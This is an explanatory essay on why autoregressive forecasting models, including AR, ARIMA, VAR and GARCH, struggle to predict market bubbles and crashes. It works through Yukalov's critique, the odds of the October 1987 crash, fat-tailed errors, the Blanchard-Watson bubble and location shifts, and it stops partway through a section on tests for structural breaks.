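# Why autoregressive models struggle to predict bubbles and crashes

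## Autoregressive models and the case against them

An autoregressive (AR) model is an equation that forecasts a series of numbers as a weighted sum of the series' own recent values plus a random error. Economists use AR models to forecast inflation, output and interest rates, and analysts have tried them for decades on the prices of shares, currencies and commodities. The models need little computation, are well understood, and are often accurate enough when the next quarter resembles the last one. But the physicist Vyacheslav Yukalov argues in *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023), a review of mathematical models of society, that autoregressive methods cannot predict bubbles and crashes even in principle.

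Anyone deciding whether a model built on past prices can warn of a crash needs to know why such models fail. The equation might be too simple to reproduce a boom and a collapse. Its coefficients might describe market conditions that no longer hold. Or past prices might carry too little information about the coming crash, in which case a more sophisticated model with the same inputs would also fail. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the only remedy for the last may be to find other data.

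### The equation and its relatives

The simplest autoregression, AR(1), uses only the latest value:

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the value in period $t$, $c$ is a constant, and the coefficient $\phi$ sets how much of the last value carries over. The error $\varepsilon_t$ averages zero, and past values of the series don't help forecast it. In finance $y$ is usually a return, the percentage or logarithmic change in a price over one period. A share that goes from 100 to 110 has a return of 10 percent, or about 9.5 percent in logarithms.

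In an invented example with $c = 0.4$ and $\phi = 0.2$, the market has just risen by 5.5 percent in a month. Setting the unknown error to zero gives a forecast for next month of 0.4 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.5 percent. Putting that forecast back into the equation gives 0.7 percent for the month after, then 0.54, and later forecasts approach the long-run mean of 0.5, which is $c/(1-\phi)$. If the market instead drops by 20 percent next month, the error term is −21.5 percentage points, the whole difference between the forecast and the actual return.

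An AR(p) model extends the sum to the last $p$ values, each with its own coefficient. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model replaces the series with its period-to-period changes, repeatedly if needed to remove a trend, and adds a weighted sum of recent errors. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together and lets each depend on past values of all of them, so three variables with four lags need 36 coefficients.

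A series is stationary when its mean, its variance and its correlations over time do not change. The invented returns are stationary in the long run because $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1, so every shock fades. Share prices mostly are not stationary, which is why forecasters take differences or work with returns. But an autoregression does not have to be stationary. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that the condition that makes a VAR stable restricts its coefficients and does not define the model. When $\phi$ is exactly 1, shocks never fade, and when it is above 1, deviations grow. The objection that autoregressions can describe only calm series that return to their mean is therefore wrong about the equation, though it may hold for the versions that people usually fit.

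Autoregressive models became the standard toolkit after the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published *Time Series Analysis* in 1970. Their book taught forecasters to difference a series until it looks stationary, choose the number of lags from its correlations with its own past, estimate the coefficients, and check that the leftover errors look random. This routine needs no theory of what drives the series, and a small model has few enough coefficients to estimate from a short series. Christopher Sims brought the VAR into macroeconomics. Chen and Wang attribute its appeal partly to the tools developed for it, such as those for following a shock as it spreads from one variable to the next or testing whether one series helps to forecast another. They still regard the VAR as the natural starting point for small systems.

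People could use autoregressive models without believing that economies are linear. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, an overview of tools for studying systems with many interacting parts, recommends trying a linear model first for pure prediction, even to someone who knows that the real dynamics are highly nonlinear. A linear model is hard to beat on ordinary days, which are far more common than crashes.

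### Bubbles, crashes and markets out of equilibrium

Economists usually define a bubble as a price that the expectation of resale holds above an asset's fundamental value, which is the present value of the income investors expect the asset to pay. Because nobody observes fundamental value directly, many statistical tests look for explosive growth, a narrower pattern in which deviations grow by a constant proportion each period.

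Some physicists define bubbles by the shape of the series alone, without reference to fundamental value. *Weighted Fixed Points in Self-Similar Analysis of Time Series* (Yukalov and Gluzman, 1999) defines a time-series bubble as a fast rise that turns abruptly into a drop lasting about one time step. This definition is easy to apply afterwards but of little use as a warning, because a price that is still rising doesn't yet qualify.

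A crash is a fall much larger and faster than the usual variation of the series, and how fast a fall looks depends on how often the series is measured. Gluzman and Yukalov, in *Booms and Crashes in Self-Similar Markets* (1998), count a sharp fall as a crash if it takes about as long as the gap between observations. Their examples of bursting bubbles include Swiss industrial shares, which lost 17.5 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 1987, and Argentine exports, which fell by about 17 percent between 1981 and 1982. In yearly data, a twelve-month slide and a one-afternoon collapse can show up as the same drop, so a claim to have predicted a crash means little unless the reader knows the time step.

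In a nonequilibrium market, feedback among traders drives prices away from any resting point instead of back to it. Yukalov models this by measuring mispricing as $x = \log(p/p^*)$, where $p$ is the price and $p^*$ the fundamental price, and including a term $\alpha x$ in the force that changes the price's drift. If $\alpha$ is negative, traders correct the mispricing, pushing harder the further the price is from $p^*$. If $\alpha$ is positive, they speculate on the mispricing and push the price further away. His full model adds terms for herding, in which traders watch and copy one another.

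In his account, the same market can look almost stationary and efficient at some times and be far from equilibrium at others. This makes forecasting hard because most of the data will come from the quiet periods.

### Two meanings of structural stability

Yukalov's case against autoregressions turns on the phrase "structural stability", which has two quite different meanings.

In econometrics, structural stability means that a model's parameters stay constant. If the coefficient $\phi$ was 0.2 before a change in trading rules and is 0.6 afterwards, the series has a structural break, and forecasts that still use 0.2 will be inaccurate. Structural stability is an assumption about the world during the period covered by the data and the forecast, and there are statistical tests for it.

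In dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how systems evolve over time, a system is structurally stable if its behaviour stays qualitatively the same after any small change to its equations. For example, in AR(1) without the constant and the error, a deviation shrinks by a tenth each period when $\phi = 0.9$, and it still shrinks towards zero if $\phi$ changes to 0.89 or 0.91. When $\phi = 1$, the deviation stays constant, but it fades if $\phi$ falls to 0.99 and grows without limit if $\phi$ rises to 1.01. The equation is therefore structurally stable at $\phi = 0.9$ but not at $\phi = 1$.

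The two properties can come apart in either direction. A coefficient that sits at exactly 1 for a century is perfectly constant, which satisfies the econometrician, yet the equation is not structurally stable in the mathematician's sense. A coefficient that jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 is a structural break, although deviations fade smoothly both before and after it. Evidence that parameters have shifted is therefore no evidence that the market has reached a point where its behaviour changes in kind. (In what follows the phrase means constant parameters unless the text says otherwise.)

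### What Yukalov claims, and on what grounds

Yukalov makes the claim in a section on time series analysis, just after presenting his own forecasting method. He writes that standard autoregressive methods rest on "presumed structural stability and linearity" and therefore "cannot in principle predict" market movements that are unstable, nonlinear and far from equilibrium, such as booms and crashes. His sentence contains three claims that need different evidence.

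One argument against autoregressive models is that their linearity prevents them from forecasting bubbles and crashes. In a linear model with a long-run mean, doubling every past deviation from that mean doubles the forecast deviation too, and there is no level at which a rise turns into a fall. Linearity restricts the average forecast but not the errors around it. Chen and Wang note that a linear mean does not require normally distributed errors, so a plain autoregression can give large falls a realistic probability. But if the errors are drawn from the same distribution each time, that probability will be the same every month.

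Another objection is that autoregressive models assume structural stability, which prevents them from forecasting bubbles and crashes, presumably because coefficients estimated in quiet years do not hold in a panic. Chen and Wang rightly separate this problem from nonlinearity. A threshold model, which changes its equation when an observed variable crosses a set level, is nonlinear but can keep all its parameters fixed, while a VAR with drifting coefficients stays linear as its parameters change. If constant parameters are the real obstacle, a forecaster could in theory let them vary and still use an autoregression.

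The boldest claim against autoregressive models is that they cannot predict bubbles and crashes even in principle. Supporting it requires an argument that covers every autoregression, with any number of lags and any amount of data, because a long record of missed crashes would show only that the models fitted so far did not work. The argument must also show that some other kind of model could forecast crashes from past prices, since otherwise the defect is not specific to autoregressions.

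In the passage, Yukalov supports the claim with citations rather than such an argument. He cites the economist Wei-Bin Zhang's *Synergetic Economics* (1991), a book on instability, sudden change and chaos in economic models. He then takes two remarks from S. E. Woods's investment book *Through the Money Labyrinth* (1994): that weather is easier to forecast than share prices, and that the essence of standard autoregressive models is "garbage in, garbage out". The second remark is a complaint about data more than about equations. The passage reports no forecasting test, such as fitting an autoregression to the months before a crash and counting its hits and misses.

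Zhang's book bears only indirectly on the question. It treats structural stability in a chapter on the mathematics of dynamic systems, alongside bifurcation and catastrophe theory, so the term has its mathematical meaning there. In the tenth chapter, *Implications of Synergetic Economics* (1991), Zhang argues that linearization and stability are limited cases in economic evolution, and that a small shift in parameters can change a system's behaviour qualitatively. Once the system is unstable, the nonlinear terms matter a great deal, which is a good reason to distrust a linear approximation near a turning point. But this is a result about theoretical models, and how much error the approximation causes with real prices is an empirical question.

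Yukalov's intended meaning of structural stability is also unclear. The stability section of his review defines Lagrange, Poincaré and Lyapunov stability, which all concern the path of a solution, but not structural stability. The source he cites suggests the mathematical sense. But his statement that autoregressive methods *presume* structural stability fits constant parameters better, because a standard autoregression assumes constant parameters but does not, by definition, keep $\phi$ away from 1.

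Earlier versions of the claim differ on the cause of the failure. In *Resummation Methods for Analyzing Time Series* (1998), Gluzman and Yukalov accepted that modelling a series with random equations is reasonable near a stationary state, but objected that it cannot accurately capture sudden changes. In *Weighted Fixed Points* (1999), Yukalov and Gluzman wrote of a "principal inability" to account for booms and crashes with any given model. In *Self-similar approach to market analysis* (2001), Yukalov argued that regression models suit stable dynamics with repeated events, such as seasonal variation, but fail on markets. The 1999 wording is the broadest. If it is right, nonlinear equations of fixed form should fail too, so linearity is not the cause.

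Farmer and Foley made a similar complaint about models of the whole economy, rather than of share prices, in *The economy needs agent-based modelling* (2009), an opinion piece published in *Nature* during the financial crisis. They wrote that statistical models fitted to past data forecast successfully a few quarters ahead while conditions stay much the same, but "fail in the face of great change". This is the objection about constant parameters, or close to it. They don't mention linearity or claim that the models fail in principle and, like Yukalov, they offer no test.

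The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *macroeconomics from the bottom up* recounts a story that critics often tell. In 2006 the Federal Reserve used its macroeconometric model to predict what would happen if house prices dropped by 20 percent, and the answer was "Not much". The story is damning, but slightly beside the point for crash warnings, because the Fed supplied the fall in prices as an assumption and the model was wrong about the consequences.

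*Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023), a paper on estimating the current state of the economy, makes a milder case. It lists ARIMA's assumptions as stationary data after differencing, a linear model and constant parameters. It argues that all three can be restrictive during large shocks, when accurate guidance matters most. Few forecasters would disagree, but it is much less clear whether the evidence supports the stronger claim that autoregressive models "cannot in principle" predict bubbles and crashes.

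We can find out by checking the possible faults one at a time. We start with the equation and work out which paths a fitted autoregression can forecast. We then ask whether the relationships in the data have shifted, and how much any model, linear or not, can predict from past prices. Only then can we fairly compare the alternatives: tests for explosive growth while it is under way, models that switch between regimes or run an autoregression backwards in time, price curves with a built-in turning point, simulations of traders who imitate one another, and neural networks trained on many series. Finally, we score each method on warnings that forecasters could have issued at the time, and count false alarms against it.

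## Work out what a fitted autoregression can forecast

Once an analyst has estimated the coefficients of an autoregression, they can calculate forecasts for every future period, using each forecast to calculate the next. If these models can't predict crashes because they are linear, that limitation should be visible in the forecast paths this procedure can produce.

### Three paths from one lag

In the AR(1) equation, let $\mu = c/(1-\phi)$. A series that sits exactly at $\mu$ stays there until a shock moves it. Subtracting $\mu$ from both sides and dropping the error leaves

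$$\hat y_{t+1} - \mu = \phi\,(y_t - \mu)$$

so the forecast deviation from $\mu$ is $\phi$ times the present one. Each further step multiplies by $\phi$ again, and the forecast $h$ periods ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \mu + \phi^h (y_t - \mu)$$

Suppose that the logarithm of a share index stands 10 points (very roughly 10 percent) above its reference level, and that the monthly errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Three values of $\phi$ give three different futures:

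| Coefficient | Forecast deviation after 1 month | After 12 months | After 24 months | Standard deviation of the 12-month forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| 1.05 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 32.3 | 18.6 |

If the coefficient is below one, the forecast moves back toward the mean $\mu$, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it is exactly one, a unit root, $\mu$ doesn't exist and the forecast is a flat line at the latest value, or a sloping straight line if the constant $c$ isn't zero. If it is above one, an explosive root, the forecast grows without limit.

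None of these paths contains a turning point. If $\phi$ is positive, the forecast for a series above $\mu$ stays above $\mu$ at every horizon. An explosive root can produce a forecast of endless decline, but only if the price is already below $\mu$. A negative $\phi$ makes the forecast switch sides of $\mu$ every period, which looks nothing like a boom and a bust.

*Autoregressive Models*, a chapter of an online time-series textbook, notes that people rarely use coefficients above one, the explosive case. *Estimating and Applying Autoregression Models Via Their Eigensystem Representation* (Krippner, 2023) offers an estimation method that can rule out explosive behaviour. The usual treatment of share prices has a similar effect. Analysts who follow Box and Jenkins first difference the log price to get returns, then fit a stationary autoregression to the returns. After a few periods the return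 forecast settles at its mean, so the log price forecast becomes a straight line. Analysts set this long-run shape when they choose the model, before they estimate any coefficients.

The last column of the table matters as much as the forecast path. The forecast error after $h$ months is a weighted sum of the shocks in those months, with variance $\sigma^2(1 + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{2(h-1)})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single month's shock. In the unit-root row, if the shocks are normally distributed, the index has about a 7 percent chance of ending the year more than 20 points below its forecast. So even a very simple model can account for a large fall over twelve months, though it has far more trouble accounting for one in a single day.

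### Turning points from two lags

A second lag makes turning points possible. Krippner explains that the forecast from an AR(2) with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ oscillates when $\phi_1^2 + 4\phi_2 < 0$, because the roots of the characteristic equation are then complex. Each cycle lasts $2\pi/\theta$ periods, where $\cos\theta = \phi_1/(2\sqrt{-\phi_2})$, and the swings shrink or grow by a factor of $\sqrt{-\phi_2}$ each period.

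An autoregression with $\phi_1 = 1.645$ and $\phi_2 = -0.9025$ produces a twelve-month cycle whose swings shrink by 5 percent a month. If a price was 6 points above its norm last month and is 10 above it now, the model forecasts a peak of 11 above the norm next month, a return to the norm in month four and a low of about 8 below it in month seven. A linear model can therefore forecast a boom, a peak and a fall, contrary to the blanket claim that linear models can't forecast turning points.

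The best-known use of such a model has nothing to do with markets. The number of sunspots rises and falls roughly every 11 years, and in 1927 the statistician Udny Yule proposed an equation for it that, with an 11-year cycle, becomes

$$X_t = \alpha + 1.68\,X_{t-1} - X_{t-2} + W_t$$

where $W_t$ is the random error. *Autoregressive Models* compares an AR(2) with a fixed sine wave plus noise, on yearly data from 1700 to 2023. The AR(2) fits much better because its errors push the cycle itself around, so that peaks can vary in height and arrive a little early or late. A simulated path looks much like the real record, except that some of the sunspot numbers are negative. The linear equation has no floor at zero.

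Bubbles don't behave like sunspots. In the price example, the forecast fall from peak to trough takes six months, half the cycle, however high the peak. If the deviations had been 12 and 20 instead of 6 and 10, the forecast would peak at 22 in the same month. The height of the price doesn't affect when the forecast turns, so an analyst who thinks that overpriced markets are closer to collapse can't express that belief in this equation.

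The model also can't make booms slow and crashes fast if its errors are normal. *Autoregressive Models* shows that a stationary AR(1) with normal errors is reversible: a chart of the series has the same statistical properties from right to left as from left to right. The same holds with more lags. A long climb and a sudden drop, read backwards, are a sudden jump and a long decline, so a reversible model must produce the two patterns equally often. *Conditional Moments of Noncausal Alpha-Stable Processes and the Prediction of Bubble Crash Odds* shows that autoregressions that run backwards in time can produce one pattern more often than the other if extreme errors are common enough.

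More lags add little to the shapes a forecast can take. According to Krippner, the forecast of an autoregression of any order is a sum of AR(1) and AR(2) pieces, apart from special cases with repeated roots. Two decaying pieces can add up to a single hump, in which the series rises for a while and then sinks back slowly. Two explosive pieces can produce something that resembles a crash. With roots of 1.05 and 1.2, a price that has just risen from 9.76 to 10 points above its norm is forecast to rise slowly for four months and then fall faster and faster. But this forecast would be a poor reason to sell, because the fall never stops and because the same equation would forecast an endless rise if the deviation had been growing by more than 5 percent a month.

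### The odds of 19 October 1987

Models of daily share returns have little of this flexibility. Suppose that an analyst estimates an AR(1) with a mean of 0.03 percent, a coefficient of 0.1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1 percent. If the market falls by 3 percent today, the forecast for tomorrow is

$$0.03 + 0.1 \times (-3 - 0.03) = -0.27 \text{ percent}$$

The forecast for the day after is almost exactly zero, and on the third day it is 0.027 percent, close to the mean again. Today's fall lowers the sum of all future daily forecasts by about a third of a percentage point. This model would forecast a 20 percent fall tomorrow only if the market fell by 200 percent today.

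A large fall can therefore come only from the error term, and its probability depends on the distribution the analyst assumes. With normal errors, a return 20 standard deviations below its forecast, here a fall of about 20 percent, has a probability of about 3 in $10^{89}$. *What Caused the 1987 Stock Market Crash and Lessons for the 2008 Crash* reports that the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 20.46 percent on Monday 19 October 1987, the largest one-day percentage fall in its history.

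Chandrashekaran (1998), in *October's Market Demons*, asks whether this calculation is fair. The crash was the worst of more than 25,000 daily returns over a century, and the worst of many draws is naturally more extreme than a single draw. This matters for moderate falls. With a daily standard deviation of 0.96 percent, the figure for the two decades Chandrashekaran studied, a fall of 4 percent or more has a probability of 0.0012 percent on any one day but about 26 percent over a hundred years. For a fall of 20 percent it makes no practical difference, because 25,000 chances at 3 in $10^{89}$ give a total probability of less than 1 in $10^{84}$.

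Monthly data make the crash look less improbable. The index lost 21.5 percent over all of October 1987, and monthly returns have a standard deviation of about 4 percent. Chandrashekaran puts the probability of at least one month that bad in a century at 0.0067 percent. That is small, but someone might report it without suspecting a mistake. The loss was about the same size in both cases, and only the time step differs.

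### What fat tails repair

These absurd probabilities come from the normal distribution, which an autoregression doesn't need. Chandrashekaran repeats the calculation with Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out much more slowly. Its "degrees of freedom" set how fat the tails are, with lower numbers meaning fatter tails. The probability that a century contains at least one day as bad as 19 October 1987 then becomes:

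| Distribution of daily returns | Probability in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Normal | Practically zero |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.5 percent |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 8.9 percent |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43 percent |

Under a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a crash that large could easily happen once in a century. This distribution also did better in Chandrashekaran's two formal tests. Both firmly rejected the normal curve and the t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, while only one rejected the version with 3, and only at the 5 percent level.

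But the choice between 3 and 5 degrees of freedom depends heavily on the crash. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values, is almost 80 in Chandrashekaran's sample with 19 October included and 7.5 without it. A t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of 6. So an analyst who had seen every return except that one might well have chosen 5 degrees and put the chance of such a day at 1.5 percent a century. Fat tails are an improvement, but it's hard to know how fat they should be until the crash has happened.

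They also don't help predict when a crash will happen. A 43 percent chance per century is roughly 1 in 44,000 on each trading day, and it is the same on the eve of the crash as on any quiet day in 1985. A bank can use that number to decide how much capital to hold, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to sell this week.

### What GARCH repairs

To make the risk vary from day to day, analysts often turn to GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. Heteroskedasticity means that the variance changes. Robert Engle published the original version, ARCH, in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev generalized it in 1986. As Engle (2001) explains, the point is to forecast the changing variance instead of correcting for it as a nuisance. In the most common version the variance of today's error is

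$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + a\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

where $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is yesterday's error, $\sigma_{t-1}^2$ is yesterday's variance, and $\omega$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the analyst estimates. Big errors raise the forecast variance, which then sinks back towards its long-run level.

Adding this to the daily example, with $\omega = 0.02$, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.88$, keeps the long-run standard deviation at 1 percent. An error of −3 points on an ordinary day raises the next day's variance to 0.02 + 0.90 + 0.88 = 1.80, a standard deviation of 1.34 percent. The chance of another fall of more than 3 percent the next day rises from 0.3 percent to 2.1 percent. Half of the increase in variance remains about 34 trading days later.

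The chance of a *rise* of more than 3 percent also goes up, from 0.05 percent to 0.7 percent, but the forecast return remains −0.27 percent, because GARCH widens the range of outcomes around the forecast without changing the forecast itself. The equation squares the error, so a jump of 3 points would have raised the variance just as much as a drop of 3 points. Some later versions give falls more weight than rises, but they still forecast the size of the next move, not its direction.

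Chandrashekaran tested GARCH on the 1987 crash, estimating the coefficients from 1,906 daily returns between March 1980 and September 1987, so the fit used no data from the crash.

| Date in October 1987 | S&P 500 return (percent) | Standard deviation forecast for that day (percent) | Size of the surprise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | +1.66 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 14 | −2.95 | 1.08 | 2.8 |
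| 15 | −2.34 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| 16 | −5.16 | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| 19 | −20.47 | 1.55 | 13.3 |
| 20 | +5.33 | 4.01 | 1.3 |
| 21 | +9.10 | 4.04 | 2.2 |
| 26 | −8.28 | 4.15 | 2.0 |

Before the crash, three bad days in a row had raised the forecast standard deviation by about half in under a week. But the crash was still 13 standard deviations from the forecast, which has a probability of about 2 in $10^{40}$ with normal errors. The forecast standard deviation rose above 4 percent only on the day after the crash. Fiszeder and Perczak count this slow response to abrupt changes among the main weaknesses of GARCH models that use only closing prices, and argue for using each day's high and low as well.

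Combining GARCH with fat tails gives more sensible odds. If the errors follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the standard deviations in the table, the probability of a fall as large as the one on 19 October was about 1 in 34,000 on the 13th and 1 in 11,000 on the 19th. The risk had tripled, but few investors would sell their shares over a risk that small, so the model still doesn't give a usable warning.

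An alarm set at a daily risk forecast of 1.55 percent would have caught the crash of 19 October 1987, but it would also have been on at the end of December. Chandrashekaran's forecast for then, with coefficients re-estimated on data up to that point, was 1.60 percent, slightly higher than the forecast for 19 October. A trader who read the very high forecasts for 20 and 21 October as a sign of further falls would have sold just before gains of 5 and 9 percent.

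Monthly data gave no early signal. The GARCH forecast of risk fell slightly as the crash approached, from 4.36 percent for September to 4.34 percent for October, then rose to 7.41 percent for November.

GARCH-type forecasts did much better in 2008. In *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, Brownlees, Engle and Kelly (2011) tested whether volatility forecasts for share indices and exchange rates broke down in the turmoil late that year. Surprisingly, one-day-ahead forecasts tracked the crisis well, and even a month ahead the volatility should have stayed within risk managers' 1 percent confidence intervals. A likely reason is that volatility stayed high for months in 2008, so the forecasts had time to adjust, whereas most of the damage in 1987 came in one day. Even so, forecasts based on past returns could not anticipate news. In *Volatility During the Financial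 Crisis Through the Lens of High Frequency Data*, Banulescu, Hansen and colleagues (2016) found that some of the largest volatility shocks of the crisis coincided with the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers.

Option prices might add information to a GARCH forecast. Options cost more when traders expect bigger moves, so an analyst can calculate an "implied" volatility from the price. Chandrashekaran found that the implied volatility of the S&P 500 rose from 13.3 percent a year in July 1996 to 20.3 percent in July 1997, while the GARCH forecast rose only from 14.1 to 15.6 percent. On 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones index fell by 554 points, its largest drop in points up to then. Chandrashekaran takes the rise in implied volatility as a sign that option traders had expected the turbulence. That seems generous, since the options had less than a month to run, so the July prices covered only July. The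 figures are better evidence for combining option prices with GARCH forecasts, which Chandrashekaran also recommends.

### A bubble with a correct linear forecast

The 1987 figures don't show whether a nonlinear equation for the average return would have helped. The theoretical bubble Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson proposed in 1982 is a cleaner test, because its rules are simple enough to work out the best possible forecast. Investors in this model knowingly hold an overpriced asset because the gains while the bubble lasts make up for the risk that it bursts.

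Let $B_t$ be the size of the bubble, the gap between the price and the fundamental value. Suppose that investors require a return of 0.5 percent a month and that the bubble has a 95 percent chance of surviving each month. For the average return to come out at 0.5 percent, a surviving bubble must grow by a factor of 1.005/0.95, or about 1.058:

$$B_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1.058\,B_t & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases}$$

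The bubble survives the year with probability $0.95^{12}$, or 54 percent, and is then about 96 percent larger. Otherwise it falls to zero. The correct mean forecast is therefore 0.54 × 1.96 + 0.46 × 0 = 1.06, a rise of 6 percent, although neither outcome is close to that.

This mean forecast is linear. It multiplies the bubble by 1.005 each month, as an AR(1) with no constant and a slightly explosive root would. Its errors average zero, but the bubble modestly exceeds the forecast in 19 months out of 20 and collapses to zero in the other. The forecast does not distinguish this pattern from ordinary noise. A more flexible model would not do better on average. A neural network that learned to minimise squared errors from unlimited examples of this bubble would also multiply by 1.005.

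The chance of a crash can even change without affecting the mean forecast. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes versions in which the survival probability depends on the bubble's age, its size or economic news. Suppose that this probability drops from 95 to 80 percent for one month. The crash hazard, the probability of a crash in the next period given that none has come yet, then rises from 5 to 20 percent. Investors will hold the asset only if a surviving bubble grows by 25.6 percent that month, which keeps the average return, and therefore the mean forecast, at 0.5 percent.

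Estimating the model from real data would make the forecast worse. An analyst who fits an AR(1) to a bubble that hasn't burst yet sees it grow by 5.8 percent every month. The estimated coefficient is 1.058, the fit is perfect, and the forecast for the coming year is a rise of 96 percent. The equation has the right form, but the estimate doesn't account for the risk of a crash because the sample doesn't contain one.

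### How far linearity is to blame

Linearity seriously weakens an autoregression's forecasts if crashes depend on how high the price has climbed. Suppose every bubble burst when the price reached 50 percent above fundamental value. A simple rule could predict when the crash would come, but an autoregression fitted to the climb would forecast more growth until the peak. Yukalov's objection would then be correct.

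If crashes strike at random, as in the Blanchard and Watson bubble, the mean is a poor summary of what could happen, because the outcome is either a large gain or a total loss. The mean from a nonlinear model would be just as poor. A forecaster would have to model the probability of a crash separately, but could still use a linear equation for the mean.

The most implausible probabilities, such as 3 in $10^{89}$, come from assuming normal errors with constant variance, not from linearity. Analysts can drop normality and constant variance without changing the autoregression. So Yukalov is right that an ordinary fitted autoregression won't give the date of a crash, but blaming linearity requires evidence that real prices follow some nonlinear pattern before they reverse.

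## Check whether the relationships in the data have shifted

Yukalov also objects that even an autoregression of the right form can forecast badly if its coefficients no longer hold. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry, who have studied such failures since the 1990s, attribute them mostly to location shifts, which change the long-run mean or trend of a series. They find that many other parameter changes do little harm to a forecast.

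### Which changes ruin a forecast

*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) traces forecast errors to seven sources. The sources that push the errors in one direction matter most.

| Source of error | Example | Same sign every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift | Average growth falls from 3 to 1 percent a year | Yes |
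| Change in another coefficient | $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | Not if the mean stays put |
| Earlier shift missing from the model | One mean fitted to two different periods | Yes |
| Wrong dynamics | An AR(1) fitted to AR(2) data | Often not |
| Inaccurate data | A first estimate of output that officials later revise | Possibly |
| Estimation error | A coefficient estimated from 40 observations | Usually not |
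| Unpredictable shocks | An ordinary month's news | No |

Suppose a series has a mean of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and its autoregressive coefficient $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the analyst still forecasts with 0.5. Each forecast now misses by an extra $0.3\,y_t$. Since $y_t$ is above zero about as often as below it, the extra errors cancel out on average, and the mean squared error rises only from 1 to 1.25. Pesaran and Timmermann's *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* proves more generally that forecasts stay unbiased after a change in the autoregressive coefficients or the error variance, as long as the long-run mean stays the same.

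But the long-run mean is $c/(1-\phi)$, so a change in $\phi$ can move it. With $c = 1$, the same rise in $\phi$ takes the mean from 2 to 5. The old equation's forecasts are too low by 0.6 at first, and by 1.5 once the series has settled at its new level. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this kind of change in the mean an induced shift.

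Nonlinear models can have the same weakness. Clements and Hendry stress that it affects any model whose forecasts return to a fixed long-run value, including volatility models such as ARCH. In the earlier GARCH example, the long-run standard deviation was 1 percent a day. If it doubled because $\omega$ rose from 0.02 to 0.08, the old equation's one-day-ahead forecasts would still capture most of the increase, with an average variance of 3.5 instead of 4. But its forecast of the daily standard deviation one year ahead would be close to 1 percent.

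### A mean that falls from 0 to −2

Suppose an AR(1) has $\phi = 0.5$, a mean of 0 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1. If the intercept drops from 0 to −1, the long-run mean drops to −2. The series moves there gradually, on average to −1, then −1.5, then −1.75.

An analyst who still uses the old equation forecasts half the latest value. One simple alternative is to forecast no change from the latest value. Another is to add the old equation's most recent error to its new forecast, which forecasters call an intercept correction. *Seeing into the Future* describes the purpose of this correction as putting the forecast "back on track".

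| Period after the shift | Average outcome | Old equation | No change | Old equation plus last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −1.875 | −0.875 | −1.75 | −1.875 |

The old equation's forecast is too high by 1 on average in every period, and will stay too high until someone changes the equation. Official forecasts of British productivity show the same pattern. According to the Economics Observatory, a British research website, such repeated errors occur when models keep forecasting the old mean or trend after it has shifted.

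All three methods miss the shift itself. After that, the no-change forecast's average error halves each period, and the corrected forecast is right on average from the second period on.

This protection makes forecasts less accurate when nothing has shifted. The mean squared error is then 1 for the old equation, 1.33 for the no-change forecast and 2 for the corrected one, whose error includes the last period's shock as well as the next one. After the shift, the old equation's figure also rises to 2, half of it from noise and half from bias. So in this example the correction removes the bias but doesn't improve overall accuracy. It would do so only if the shift threw the forecasts off by more than one standard deviation of the shocks. The no-change forecast does better here, at 1.58 in the second period and close to 1.33 soon after. Another compromise is to add the average of the last four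 errors, which gives a mean squared error of only 1.25 when nothing has shifted but takes four misses to remove the bias.

Clements and Hendry recommend a version of the no-change rule for growth rates, which predicts that next period's growth will equal this period's. They acknowledge that it "does not really 'forecast'" but tracks outcomes after the event.

These remedies suit lasting changes, and a stock market crash often isn't one. After the market fell 20.5 percent on 19 October 1987, a no-change forecast of the daily return would have been another fall of 20.5 percent. The market rose 5.3 percent the next day. The daily AR(1) described earlier would have forecast a fall of 2 percent and missed by 7 percentage points instead of 26. The crash was one extreme shock to returns. It was closer to a location shift in the price level, but a model of returns already allows for that because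 it starts each price forecast from the latest price. An outdated mean therefore can't be the main reason return models missed the crash on the day.

### Three tests for a break

The oldest of the standard tests, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires a suspected date. The analyst fits the autoregression once to the whole sample, then separately to the data before and after that date, and compares the sums of squared errors:

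$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

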